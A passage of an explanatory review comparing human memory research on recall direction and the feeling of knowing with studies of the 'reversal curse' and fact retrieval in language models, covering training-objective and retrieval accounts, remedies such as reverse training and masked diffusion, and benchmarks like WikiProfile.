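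The feeling of knowing also has a weakness that a better test would not remove. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, argued that people cannot directly check what is in their memory. Instead, they judge by how much comes to mind while they search, and some of that may be wrong. Koriat (1995) tested this by sorting general-knowledge questions according to how readily they prompt answers and how often those answers are right. Questions that brought more to mind produced a stronger feeling of knowing, whether or not people later recognized the answer. The feeling predicted recognition when the answers that came to mind were mostly right. When they were mostly wrong, the feeling was unrelated to recognition or was stronger when recognition was less likely. The capital of Australia is presumably such a question, since "Sydney" comes to mind so easily. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001)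 found that a familiar question also strengthens the feeling, and that partial information matters mostly when the question is familiar.

If someone can't recall a name but insists that they know it, their insistence is some evidence that the name is available in memory, though not very strong. Recognizing or recalling the name later is much better evidence.

### Recalling a pair in both directions

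Tip-of-the-tongue experiments always go from meaning to word. They are a poor test of direction because the reverse task also changes the kind of cue and the kind of answer. Experimenters who want to isolate direction use pairs of similar items instead. They show people two words, A and then B, and test some pairs by giving A and asking for B (forward recall) and others by giving B and asking for A (backward recall). These tests correspond to the direct and reverse questions, except that two random nouns have no relation to invert.

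Psychologists long assumed that forward recall was easier. According to the independent association hypothesis, studying a pair creates a link from A to B and a separate link from B to A, and either can be strong while the other is weak. The associative symmetry hypothesis holds that people store the pair as a single unit, which either word can bring back. Kahana (2002), in *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, shows what is at stake with a simple model of memory. Represent each word as a column of numbers, **a** or **b**, scaled so that multiplying a word by itself gives **a** · **a** = 1 and multiplying two unrelated words gives **a** · **b** = 0. A memory that stores only the forward link is the table of numbers

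M = **b** **a**ᵀ

where ᵀ turns a column into a row. To cue the memory with a word, multiply M by it:

M**a** = **b**(**a** · **a**) = **b**, but M**b** = **b**(**a** · **b**) = 0

The first word brings back the second, and the second brings back nothing. No better cue for **a** will help, because the table contains no link in that direction. Now store the two words as one unit:

M = (**a** + **b**)(**a** + **b**)ᵀ

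Cueing this table with either word returns the whole pair, **a** + **b**. The forward-only table is a small working example of how a language model would store a fact if the missing-entry account is right.

Most experiments have found no difference between forward and backward recall when both words in a pair come from the same pool. Kahana pointed out that equal averages can't settle whether the forward and backward links are independent. If a person has strong forward links for half the pairs and strong backward links for the other half, the two scores will be equal even though the links are independent. Researchers need to test whether a person who can recall a particular pair in one direction can also recall it in the other.

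He therefore tested every pair twice. Fifteen students at Brandeis University studied lists of 12 noun pairs, reading each pair aloud from left to right. Some pairs appeared once and others three or five times. The students took each test after a distracting task. Half the pairs kept the same direction on both tests and half switched. Average recall on the first test was 56.9% forward and 56.5% backward.

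To measure how well the first result predicted the second, he used a statistic called Yule's Q. Let *a* be the number of pairs that a student recalled both times, *d* the number recalled neither time, and *b* and *c* the numbers recalled only on the first test and only on the second. Then

Q = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*ad* + *bc*)

If a student recalled 50 pairs on both tests, 40 on neither, 5 only on the first and 5 only on the second, Q would be (2,000 − 25) / (2,000 + 25), or about 0.98. If the results of the two tests were unrelated, Q would be 0. Q averaged 0.88 when both tests ran in the same direction and 0.91 when the direction switched. In Kahana's data, recalling B from A therefore predicted whether a student could recall A from B about as well as it predicted whether they could recall B from A again.

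Kahana took this as strong support for symmetry. The result rules out independent links but, as he acknowledged, not two links that always strengthen together. A student who paid attention to a pair may have strengthened both. The first test also gave students another chance to learn the pairs they recalled. And the students knew that he might test them in either direction, so they may have studied differently from someone who merely reads a sentence.

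Forward and backward recall do differ under some conditions. Practising recall of B from A improves forward recall more than backward recall, partly because B itself becomes easier to produce. Nouns make better cues than adjectives, whichever came first during study. Kahana showed that even a perfectly symmetric memory can give unequal results if one word in a pair has more competing associations, because the word with fewer is the better cue.

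### Where human recall runs one way

Sequences are usually easier to recall forward than backward. Most English speakers can immediately say which letter follows Q, but many have to run through "L, M, N, O, P, Q" to find the one before it. Someone who knows a song by heart can usually continue from any line but may not be able to recall the line before it.

The same tendency appears in much shorter sequences. Kahana and Caplan (2002), in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists*, found that people recalled better in the forward direction with as few as three words. In *Forward and Backward Recall*, people memorized lists of four to six words, were told only afterwards which way to recall them, and were slower going backwards. People are also considerably slower to repeat a string of digits backwards. Kahana notes that when people recall a list in any order they like, the word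 they recall next is about twice as likely to be the one after the current word on the list as the one before it.

Psychologists often suppose that people recall a list backwards by repeatedly going through it forwards, stopping one item earlier each time, although the direct evidence for this is fairly weak. If so, people can recall a list backwards correctly without a link from each item to the one before it, as many do with the alphabet.

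Practice can make recall one-way even for word pairs. Waugh (1970) had people learn word pairs and then practise them 15 times in the forward direction. They got faster over the first five or six rounds, but when they switched to backward recall, their response times rose almost to where they had started. She suggested that the association in memory was still symmetrical and that only the skill of producing the answer had become directional. That distinction matters when comparing people with a language model that has practised predicting the same words in the same order many times.

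### Do animals reverse what they learn?

Researchers use a matching task to test whether animals that learn a pairing in one direction also know it in reverse. The animal sees one picture and has to choose the one that goes with it. Once it reliably picks A after seeing X, the experimenter shows A and offers X among the options. According to Navarro and Wasserman (2025), *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, monkeys and baboons failed this test in 1982, and most animals have failed it since. Pigeons sometimes pass a version of it if they have also learned to match each picture with itself. One explanation is that a pigeon treats a picture it has to respond to as different from the same picture shown as an option.

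Van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2023), in *Brain mechanisms of reversible symbolic reference*, looked for the same difference in brain activity. They exposed humans and macaque monkeys to pairs of stimuli in a fixed order, then used a scanner to measure their responses to wrong pairs. Humans showed signs of surprise at wrong pairs in both the learned order and the unpractised reverse order, while the monkeys showed surprise only in the learned order. Since nobody asked the humans to reverse the pairs, van Kerkoerle and colleagues interpreted this as a spontaneous human tendency, and proposed that it may depend on a brain network specific to humans.

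Chartier and Fagot (2022) challenged the human side of this contrast. They reviewed 37 studies and concluded that nearly all had helped people to reverse the pairs, by showing both items at once or by giving instructions that implied a two-way relation. Navarro and Wasserman responded with a task in which reversing a pair gave the wrong answer. If X went with A, then A went with something else, and on some trials X appeared as a wrong option. People chose correctly on 54% of those trials and on 71% of comparable trials without that option. The gap was about as large when the first picture disappeared a second before the options appeared. In an earlier version of the task, pigeons showed no such gap.

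People therefore reverse associations even when doing so loses them points, but how readily they do it depends on the task. *Questioning robustness of a human proto-symbolic capacity*, a study of 165 adults, replicated the effect but found that minor changes to the standard procedure badly disrupted it. The results suggest that people bring assumptions about what the task requires, and that the gap between humans and other animals may be smaller than it looks.

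### The pattern a comparison has to match

After studying a pair of words in one order, people often recall it about equally well in both directions, but this isn't true of a long sequence they have drilled, such as the alphabet. Any comparison between language models and people has to account for both results. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" links two names, so it is closer to a word pair than to the alphabet, which on its own would make the reversal curse look like an ordinary feature of memory. If a model recalls that sentence the way a person recalls the alphabet, we need to explain why it treats a pair as a sequence.

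## The view that the reversed fact was never stored

If a language model recalls a short sentence the way people recall the alphabet, more easily forwards than backwards, this is probably because it learned the sentence in only one order, as the missing-entry account holds. Facts about real celebrities are a poor test of this idea because nobody outside OpenAI knows which sentences GPT-4 was trained on. Researchers avoid this problem by training models on invented facts whose order they control.

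### Invented facts in one order

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, which they paired at random. For example, the invented Daphne Barrington was the director of "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-3 on these pairs, meaning they continued training the finished models on new text. Thirty facts always put the name before the description, and thirty others always put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. Another thirty facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model might learn from them that such facts hold in both directions.

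The test prompts used new wordings. For the description-first facts, the largest GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description 0.1% of the time when given the name. For the name-first facts, it scored 50.0% in the order it had learned and 0.0% in the other. The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. Using many more facts or different training settings didn't help, and Meta's Llama-1 failed in the same way.

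A model that scores zero could still have a weak memory of the fact. People in a tip-of-the-tongue state often get the first letter right, and a model with a faint link from the description to "Daphne Barrington" should give her name a higher probability than somebody else's. Berglund and colleagues tested this with the name-first facts. They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-3 three times each and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random one. None of the twelve runs showed a reliable difference. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probabilities were −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the random one, or roughly 1 in 35,000 and 1 in 29,000. The correct name scored slightly lower in eleven of the twelve runs, so it is unlikely that the tests simply missed a small advantage. This is the strongest single result for the missing-entry account. Anyone who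 thinks the model had stored the reversed fact has to explain why this did not make the correct name more probable.

These experiments used fine-tuning on a small set of facts, and a model might learn differently from the much more varied text in pretraining. The celebrity-parent test is the main evidence that the problem also occurs there. GPT-4 answered 33% of the reverse questions correctly, and these covered only the 1,573 celebrity-parent pairs it had itself supplied, so it failed on two-thirds of the facts it had just stated. The scoring was also generous, since Berglund and colleagues asked each reverse question ten times and counted one right answer as a success. They still call the conclusion tentative, because they couldn't check the training text. They also cite Roger Grosse and colleagues, who estimated how much individual training examples contributed to pretrained models' outputs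 and found that examples in the same order as the question mattered far more than examples in the opposite order.

### What one step of training changes

Berglund and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training procedure, which they call "myopic". A training step on "A is B" could also adjust what the weights store about B, which would help if a later question starts from B, but the procedure doesn't reward this.

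A simplified model makes the point exact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* considers a network with a single layer and a table of numbers Y, in which Y(B, A) is how strongly the presence of token A supports B as the next token. Suppose the network reads A and has to predict B. Its error is L = −log p(B), where p(B) is the probability it gave to B. Training changes each number in Y so as to reduce L, and the size of the change depends on these slopes:

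∂L/∂Y(B, A) = −β(1 − p(B))

∂L/∂Y(C, A) = β p(C), for every token C other than B

∂L/∂Y(C, B) = 0, for every token C

Here β is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the network gives to A when it makes the prediction. The first slope is negative, so training raises A's support for B. If β is 1, the slope is −0.99 when the network gives B a probability of 0.01, and it shrinks to −0.01 when that probability reaches 0.99. The second slope is positive, so training lowers A's support for every other token. The third slope is zero because B wasn't part of the text that the network was predicting from, so the table's entries for what should follow B don't change.

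If the table starts at zero, the probability of B after A therefore rises towards 1, while the probability of A after B stays at 1/V, where V is the number of tokens the network can choose from (for example, 50,000). *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) had already traced the failure to this kind of asymmetry in the weights. Both proofs concern very small networks, and the slopes above assume that training can adjust each number in the table independently of the others, which affects the result.

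### A toy memory

The forward-only table from Kahana's model of memory shows what it means for a network to hold a pair of names and still fail in one direction. Let **a** = (1, 0) stand for Cruise and **b** = (0, 1) for Pfeiffer, and store the pair as W = **b** **a**ᵀ. Written out, W has four entries:

| | Cue **a** | Cue **b** |
|---|---|---|
| Support for **a** | 0 | 0 |
| Support for **b** | 1 | 0 |

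As before, the cue **a** returns **b**, and the cue **b** returns nothing. Any cue (x₁, x₂) returns (0, x₁), so no cue can return **a**, whose first entry is 1.

Yet the table does record which two names go together. If we swap its rows and columns to get Wᵀ and multiply that by **b**, the result is (1, 0), which is **a**. Someone who could inspect the numbers could easily find Pfeiffer's son. The network can't do this, because it can only multiply a cue by W.

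This is only an illustration, since a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, has many layers and doesn't keep its facts in one small table. But it helps make the missing-entry account precise. The claim that a model "never stored" the reversed fact has to mean that no entry leads from B to A when the network runs. The weights can still contain information from which someone could work the fact out. The table can also confirm a guess, since a system that produced Cruise as a guess could feed **a** into it and get **b** back.

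### Models that know the rule but lack the fact

GPT-4 could name Pfeiffer's son when the fact was in its prompt, and weaker models can also reverse a fact in their prompts. Berglund and colleagues put an invented fact and three worked examples into the prompt, then asked for the fact in the other direction. Almost every size of GPT-3 scored 100%.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made a more careful comparison using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned the model on documents about the invented celebrities or put all the same documents in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it gave to the right name and to three wrong ones. The model was nearly perfect on reversals with the documents in the prompt, but after fine-tuning it scored close to zero, which is worse than guessing.

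The difference makes sense because the model can draw on either name when the sentence is in the prompt. If it saw the sentence only in training, it has to rely on its weights, and training changed them to predict what follows the first name.

The score below chance has a separate cause. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that it had been required to produce in training, whatever the question. This suggests a rival explanation, that the model did store a link from the description to the name but its preference for other names outweighed it. Berglund and colleagues' comparison of probabilities is evidence against this. Their random names were about as improbable as the correct ones, so the model probably had no such preference for them, and a stored link should have made the correct names more probable than the random ones.

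*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* separates the rule from the fact by training small models from scratch on synthetic families. For most families the text included both "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A", but for the test families it included only the first sentence. Asked "Who is the son of A?", the best models answered B more than 95% of the time. They had never read that B was A's son, so they must have learned how "father" and "son" relate. But that question still gives A and asks for B, and the models did far worse when given B and asked for A.

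The same study included relations that are their own inverse, such as "friend", which a model can't get wrong by misunderstanding the inverse. The models still did as badly on these as on fathers and sons when the question reversed the order of the training sentence. When facts about people's jobs appeared in both orders in training, the gap between direct and reverse questions nearly disappeared. All the text came from a few sentence templates, and the study didn't measure this gap in a model pretrained on ordinary text, so its evidence is clearest on the effect of order in a controlled setting.

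Lampinen and colleagues found one case in which fine-tuning alone produced some reversal. They built a set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the words with invented ones. The fine-tuned model did better than chance on reversed statements. They suggest that it inferred the reversed facts from other facts, as someone who has read that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings can guess that eagles are a type of bird. So a model's answer to a reverse question, right or wrong, does not prove whether it stored the reversed fact.

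### Models produce only what they have had to predict

If models fail because the reversed fact was never stored, training them to predict A from B should fix the problem, and training that doesn't do this should fail, however much text it includes. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this with two methods other than ordinary next-token prediction. In masked language modelling, the network predicts hidden words in a sentence from the words on both sides. The other method keeps the usual left-to-right network but puts a copy of the sentence with some words hidden before the full sentence, so the network has to work out the missing words as it predicts the full version.

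Both methods can make the model predict the first name in a fact, which Coda-Forno and colleagues call the source, from the name that follows it. In the crucial comparison they left everything else in place but never hid the source. The table gives the percentage of reverse questions that the models answered correctly:

| Material | Masked language modelling | Masked copy, then full sentence | Source never hidden |
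|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons of invented things | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

Ordinary next-token prediction scored close to zero on the same material. The methods in the last two rows used different base models, BERT-Large and the larger Gemma-3 4B, so the table doesn't show which method is better. The column of zeros matters most, because those models trained on many other facts in both directions and saw the source in every sentence. Without practice in predicting the source, they never produced it in answer to a reverse question.

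Another of their tests did not involve reversal. They trained a masked model on sentences of the form "A > B", hiding A or the relation but never B. When they then asked it to complete "A > ", it scored 0%. The model had used B to predict the hidden parts without learning to produce B itself. This supports the training-objective explanation more directly than any reversal result, because the model failed to complete a sentence it had seen, in the order it had seen it.

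Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked inside the models that could reverse facts to see whether they stored each fact once, in a form usable from either end, or stored each direction separately. They recorded the network's internal state just before it answered a direct question and just before it answered the reverse one, and the two states were far apart. A simple classifier also couldn't distinguish the step from a fact to its reversal from the step to certain other facts. For one method, these included unrelated facts, and for the other, they were mainly facts with the same source. Both results fit the idea that the models had a separate entry for each direction.

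The evidence about entries is weaker than the evidence about training. The two states were about to produce different names, so we should expect some distance between them even if both drew on a single stored fact. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, and Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that it could have missed a more complicated link. They also grant that someone who cares only about behaviour could credit the masked models with real generalization and treat the question of one entry or two as an implementation detail.

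### Remedies that add the missing entry

The simplest remedy is to add the reversed facts to the training data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but with names left intact. They point out that collecting more text won't solve the problem, because word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which a few words are very common and most are rare. A rare name may appear in only one position however much text a developer collects.

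Lampinen and colleagues prompted a model to list what each training sentence implied, including its reversal, and added the results to the training set before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model then did about as well on the invented celebrities as a model given all the documents in its prompt. They say this makes information in the data "more readily accessible". The phrase recalls Tulving, but it refers to the training data, not to memory. The reversed fact was implicit in the original sentences, and the added text gave the model a chance to store it.

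Other remedies change what the model has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* reported in 2023 that GLM, whose training includes filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. More recent work concentrates on masked diffusion models, which train by recovering randomly hidden tokens and write by filling in a blank text over several steps. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* fine-tuned two of them, LLaDA and Dream, on facts in one order and compared them with three ordinary left-to-right models. On T-REx, a set of general facts, accuracy on reverse questions was 81.5% for LLaDA and 35.0% for Dream, compared with 2.8% for Llama 3.1, 2.3% for Qwen 2.5 and 0% for Qwen 3.5, although Qwen 3.5 answered every direct question correctly. Dream may have done worse than LLaDA because its developers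 started from a left-to-right model.

It is less obvious than it seems why masking helps. Hiding the first word of "A is B" teaches the model to predict A when B comes later in the sentence. The reverse question has B first. The paper's explanation is that in a one-layer network the support that B gives to A is the product of two numbers:

support = α × Y(A, B)

The number Y(A, B) is a stored link from B to A, and it is the same wherever the two words appear. The weight α that the network gives to B from the position it is filling does depend on where they appear. Training the network to fill in the hidden first word increases Y(A, B), and the network can use this link to answer the reverse question if α is large enough.

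The paper tested this by changing only how a small network represents position. On ten-token sequences, all three versions learned the direct order almost perfectly. Accuracy on the reverse order was 11.5% for the version that mixes position into the stored link, 43.1% for the version that uses the same scheme as most current language models, and 99.8% for the version that keeps position almost entirely out of the link. An ordinary left-to-right network of the same size scored 0%.

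When a network of this kind still fails a reverse question, it may have stored the link but failed to retrieve it, as the retrieval account describes. An otherwise similar left-to-right network has no such link stored. Each account may therefore be right about a different type of model.

Editing experiments also support this view. Researchers can change a single fact in a model by adjusting its weights. In left-to-right models, such edits change the answer to the direct question but have very little effect on the reverse one. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) introduces an editor for diffusion models that takes one statement and writes a forward link and a reverse link separately. Accuracy on reverse questions about the edited facts rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream. Published editors for left-to-right models gained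 less than three points.

### Why next-token prediction is not the whole cause

Two lines of work show that a model trained by next-token prediction can sometimes learn to reverse a fact without training on the reversed sentence, although the results so far might suggest otherwise.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". The toy table shows how these could help. Sentences of this kind require **a** to bring back **a** and **b** to bring back **b**, so three of the four entries now have to be 1, and training says nothing about the fourth:

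| | Cue **a** | Cue **b** |
|---|---|---|
| Support for **a** | 1 | x |
| Support for **b** | 1 | 1 |

Ma and colleagues rely on a known result that training a one-layer network like theirs tends towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that is low when a table's rows resemble one another. For the table above, with x no greater than 1, the square of the nuclear norm is (x − 1)² + 4. The norm is about 2.24 if x is 0 and 2 if x is 1, so training favours x = 1, which fills in the missing entry. Without the added sentences, the table with the smallest norm that leads from **a** to **b** is the original W, which has a zero in that entry.

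Their actual proof also covers the relations between the names, and it assumes that the network represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites. In practice the method only partly worked. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 100 invented marriages, and its accuracy on reverse questions rose from about zero to about 50%. Plain sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" had no effect. The improvement came when they wrote "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated the forward facts six times. This comes close to teaching the reverse question, since "Alice's husband" stands for Bob. The method also made the model tend to answer that Bob's wife is Bob. The toy table has the same weakness, because with x = 1 the cue **b** returns **a** + **b**, and the network needs something else to choose between them.

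In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained standard left-to-right networks on abstract facts in which each person or relation was a single symbol instead of a name made of several tokens. The networks saw facts about some people in both directions and facts about the others in only one, and Wang and Sun tested them on the missing direction. With no change to the training objective, the networks' mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

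Their explanation is that an ordinary model represents a person differently when reading the name than when it is about to produce it. The model builds the first representation in its lower layers from the tokens of the name, and the second in its upper layers. If nothing connects the two, what the model learns about Pfeiffer as an answer isn't linked to Pfeiffer as the subject of a question. The assumption of independent table entries fails when a network uses one symbol in both roles, because a change made for one role can then affect the other.

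Ma and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their uninformative sentences connect a name as input with the same name as output. Reversal accuracy also fell as names got longer, from nearly 100% for names of one token to about 50% for two and about 10% for three. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025), in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, offer some further support. Their model condenses each sentence into a single internal representation and uses these representations to generate text. In a test with fathers and sons, it learned to favour the reversed statement faster than a comparable GPT-2.

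The missing-entry account can be modified to fit these findings. Next-token prediction doesn't directly create the reverse link, and whether the link forms anyway depends on how the model represents names. It forms with single symbols and many examples of reversal, but the probability test with invented celebrities showed no sign of it after ordinary fine-tuning on ordinary names. Most names in real text are several tokens long, so the second case is probably closer to how GPT-4 learned about Cruise's mother.

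### Facts that do not reverse

A model that swapped the names in every sentence would often be wrong. For example, one of the invented comparisons is that femp are more dangerous than glon, which means that glon are not more dangerous than femp. Even when a fact can be validly reversed, the reverse question may have several answers. Berglund and colleagues asked each reverse question ten times, partly because a celebrity's parent may have other children, and naming any of them would be correct.

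Remedies for the reversal curse must therefore avoid making models reverse too much. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* notes that its theory explains how a model can reuse a link from B to A, but not how the model learns which relations have an inverse. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested for this by giving their successful models the beginning of a false sentence, such as "glon are more dangerous than". A model that had merely learned that the two words go together would have completed it with "femp", but theirs never did.

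## The view that the fact is stored but the question does not retrieve it

The missing-entry account explains why models fail reverse questions, but they also fail questions that follow the order of their training text. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 could state many facts when given the opening of the relevant Wikipedia article, yet got some of the same facts wrong when asked a direct question. Word order can't explain those errors. The retrieval account holds that the question is just a poor cue, but it needs a mechanism, because it isn't obvious how a network could store a fact and still not produce it.

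### Queries, keys and values

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, describe a kind of memory that can fail in this way. Each item has a key, used to find it, and a value, which is its content. The keys are like the entries in a book's index, and the values are like the pages they point to. The system turns its current input into a query, compares the query with every key, and returns a blend of the values, weighted toward those whose keys match best.

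Suppose that sₙ is a number for how well the query matches key n, and that vₙ is the value stored with that key. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the networks behind current language models then compute

αₙ = exp(sₙ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …]

output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

where exp(s) is about 2.718 raised to the power s. Imagine a memory with two items about the band Oasis, one for the club where they first played (the Boardwalk) and one for the city they come from (Manchester). A good question about the first gig might match the two keys at 3 and 1, so the Boardwalk gets a weight of 0.88 and Manchester 0.12. A clumsier question might match them at 1 and 2, which gives the Boardwalk 0.27 and Manchester 0.73. The system now answers "Manchester", although nothing has happened to the Boardwalk entry. This is the ratio rule from research on human memory, with exp(s) as the measure of match.

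Language models apply this formula in their attention layers, but there the keys and values come from the words of the prompt. The facts a model has learned are in its weights, so the retrieval account needs something similar in the weights. Gershman and colleagues rely on a theorem that Irie and others proved in 2022 about linear layers, which multiply their input by a table of weights W. At each training step, the usual procedure adds to the table the product of that step's input, xₙ, and a correction, eₙ, that moves the output in the right direction. If the table starts as W₀, then after training

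W = W₀ + e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ + …

and the output for a new input x is

Wx = W₀x + (x₁ · x)e₁ + (x₂ · x)e₂ + …

The training inputs act as keys, the corrections as values and the new input as the query. If a question produces an input x that is orthogonal to xₙ, the input from which the model learned a fact, the product xₙ · x is zero and the correction from xₙ adds nothing to the answer. Every correction stays in the sum, so Gershman and colleagues conclude that such a layer never forgets its training inputs and can only lose access to them.

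They demonstrate this with a small network that learned to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and then T-shirts from trousers. Its accuracy on the digits fell from about 99% after the first task to about 9% after the second. They then multiplied all the keys from the digit training by a number greater than 1, and the network could classify digits again without further practice on them.

This is weaker evidence for retrieval failure than it seems. Suppose later training adds −**b** **a**ᵀ to the toy table that links Cruise to his mother, W = **b** **a**ᵀ. The table is now all zeros, and nobody could tell from it that it had ever held a fact. Doubling the first correction, **b** **a**ᵀ, would bring the fact back (2**b** **a**ᵀ − **b** **a**ᵀ = **b** **a**ᵀ), but only someone with a separate record of that correction could double it. The digit network's weights were surely not all zeros, so some trace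 of the digits may have survived. But to restore its performance, Gershman and colleagues had to know which corrections came from the digit training, and strengthening those amounts to adding part of that training back. A better question could not do this, because a question changes the query, not the weights.

The equations do establish the more modest claim that a linear layer can contain a usable entry that some inputs reach and others don't. Gershman and colleagues also use the separation of keys from values to explain the feeling of knowing in people, who might sense that a query has matched a key without retrieving the value. They call their links between these networks and the brain speculative.

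The same mechanism makes reverse questions hard for the retrieval account. Gershman and colleagues hold that a system uses keys to find values but can't recall the keys themselves. When a model learns to predict "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is", Cruise's name is part of the key, so no query can retrieve it from that entry to answer the reverse question. The retrieval account can be right about the reverse question only if the model has another entry, learned from text in which Cruise's name came after his mother's. Such an entry is plausible for a celebrity but impossible for the invented people whom Berglund and colleagues described in one order only, so their results don't count against the retrieval account for well-known facts.

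### Swapping the parts between prompts

Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, tested this view in full-sized language models. Guided by encoding specificity, they hypothesized that queries carry the retrieval cues, keys index the stored traces and values hold the content. If so, replacing the keys should make a model forget, and replacing the values should make it confidently give a different answer.

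They used seven models with 7 to 20 billion weights, and pairs of prompts with the same structure and length but different answers. Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of France and the other for the capital of Italy. They ran the France prompt but replaced its keys, values or both with those from the Italy prompt, in the attention layers and only until the model had produced its first token. When they replaced only the values, the models gave the other prompt's answer between 50% (Olmo 2) and 90% (Qwen 2.5) of the time. When they replaced both, every model did so 100% of the time. When they replaced only the keys, the models didn't switch to the other answer, but they answered the original question correctly only about 30% to 40% of the time.

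Dinh and colleagues compare the last result to a tip-of-the-tongue state, in which the content is present but the search fails. But the attention layers compute these keys and values from the prompt, so replacing both in effect gives the model the Italy prompt, and "Rome" is the expected answer. The experiment shows that values carry content through the attention layers and that keys direct the model to it. It doesn't show that "Paris" was stored in the weights as a value that the wrong keys failed to retrieve. Replacing the keys also disrupts everything else that attention does, and random keys might have done as much damage.

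Another of their experiments bears more directly on stored memories. They collected passages from old books, including *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, that each model could continue word for word. The continuation wasn't in the prompt, so it must have been stored in the model's weights. They then set the keys of distinctive words in the prompt, such as "dormouse" and "caterpillar", to zero in a few parts of the attention layers. In most of the models, but not the two Llama 2 models, this damaged recitation more than doing the same to random words. When they changed every attention layer in the Olmo 2 models, recitation collapsed if they targeted distinctive words but barely suffered if they targeted random ones. Distinctive words in the prompt therefore act as cues to stored text. But those words came from the passage itself, so the experiment doesn't show how well a question in other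 words would work.

### The same fact in different words

If questions work as cues, rewording a question should sometimes bring out a fact that the original wording missed. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tested this on BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. Researchers had been measuring BERT's knowledge with one handwritten sentence for each kind of fact, such as "DirectX is developed by ___". BERT completed that sentence with "Intel", but it completed "DirectX is created by ___" with the correct answer, "Microsoft". The paper argued that any single prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model knows.

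"How Can We Know What Language Models Know?" (Jiang et al., 2020) tested alternative prompts for 41 kinds of fact. Some came from Wikipedia sentences that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact, and others from translating a prompt into German and back. The handwritten prompts found 31.1% of the facts, and the best combination of prompts found 39.6%. Counting a fact whenever at least one prompt in the best set succeeded raised the total to 52.6%. In a prompt about athletes' positions, changing "plays in" to "plays at" raised accuracy by 23 points.

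With dozens of prompts per fact, some of those successes are bound to be lucky. More than half of the people in the native-language questions spoke French, and a program that always gave the most common answer to each kind of question would have scored 22.0%. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, warns that researchers who optimize prompts may fit them to the likely answers instead of drawing out what the model has stored. Jiang and colleagues partly addressed this by giving every distinct answer equal weight. The program that always gave the most common answer then scored only 2.2%, while counting a fact as correct if any prompt succeeded still raised BERT's score from 22.8% to 38.0%.

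Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, had experts check every rewording and ended up with 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact. The larger version of BERT, choosing from a list of possible answers, got 48.1% of the facts right with the standard wording, 65.7% with at least one wording and 29.5% with every wording. It gave the same answer to two versions of a sentence, such as "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___", only 61% of the time.

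The model knows either two-thirds of the facts or fewer than a third, depending on which of these numbers we count as knowledge. It did not produce about a third of the facts under any wording, although there were more than eight wordings per kind of fact on average. From this, Elazar and colleagues inferred that the model hadn't stored a large part of what they tested, a conclusion that supporters of the retrieval account would not draw.

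### WikiProfile

BERT is tiny by current standards. For large models, the main evidence that they have facts they can't retrieve comes from Calderon and colleagues, who built WikiProfile to separate facts a model lacks from facts it can't retrieve. They started from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages and had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out facts, write questions about them and search the web for signs that a question had more than one answer. They dropped a fact if any question about it failed these checks. This left 2,150 facts, with ten questions about each.

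One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Two of the ten tasks test whether a model has encoded the fact. In one, the model reads the Wikipedia paragraph up to the words "along with bassist" and continues it. In the other, it reads the same text and is then asked for the bassist's name. These passages have a median length of 100 words. Four more tasks test whether the model knows the fact without the passage. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, and each pair has one question close to Wikipedia's wording and one in conversational English. The last four tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

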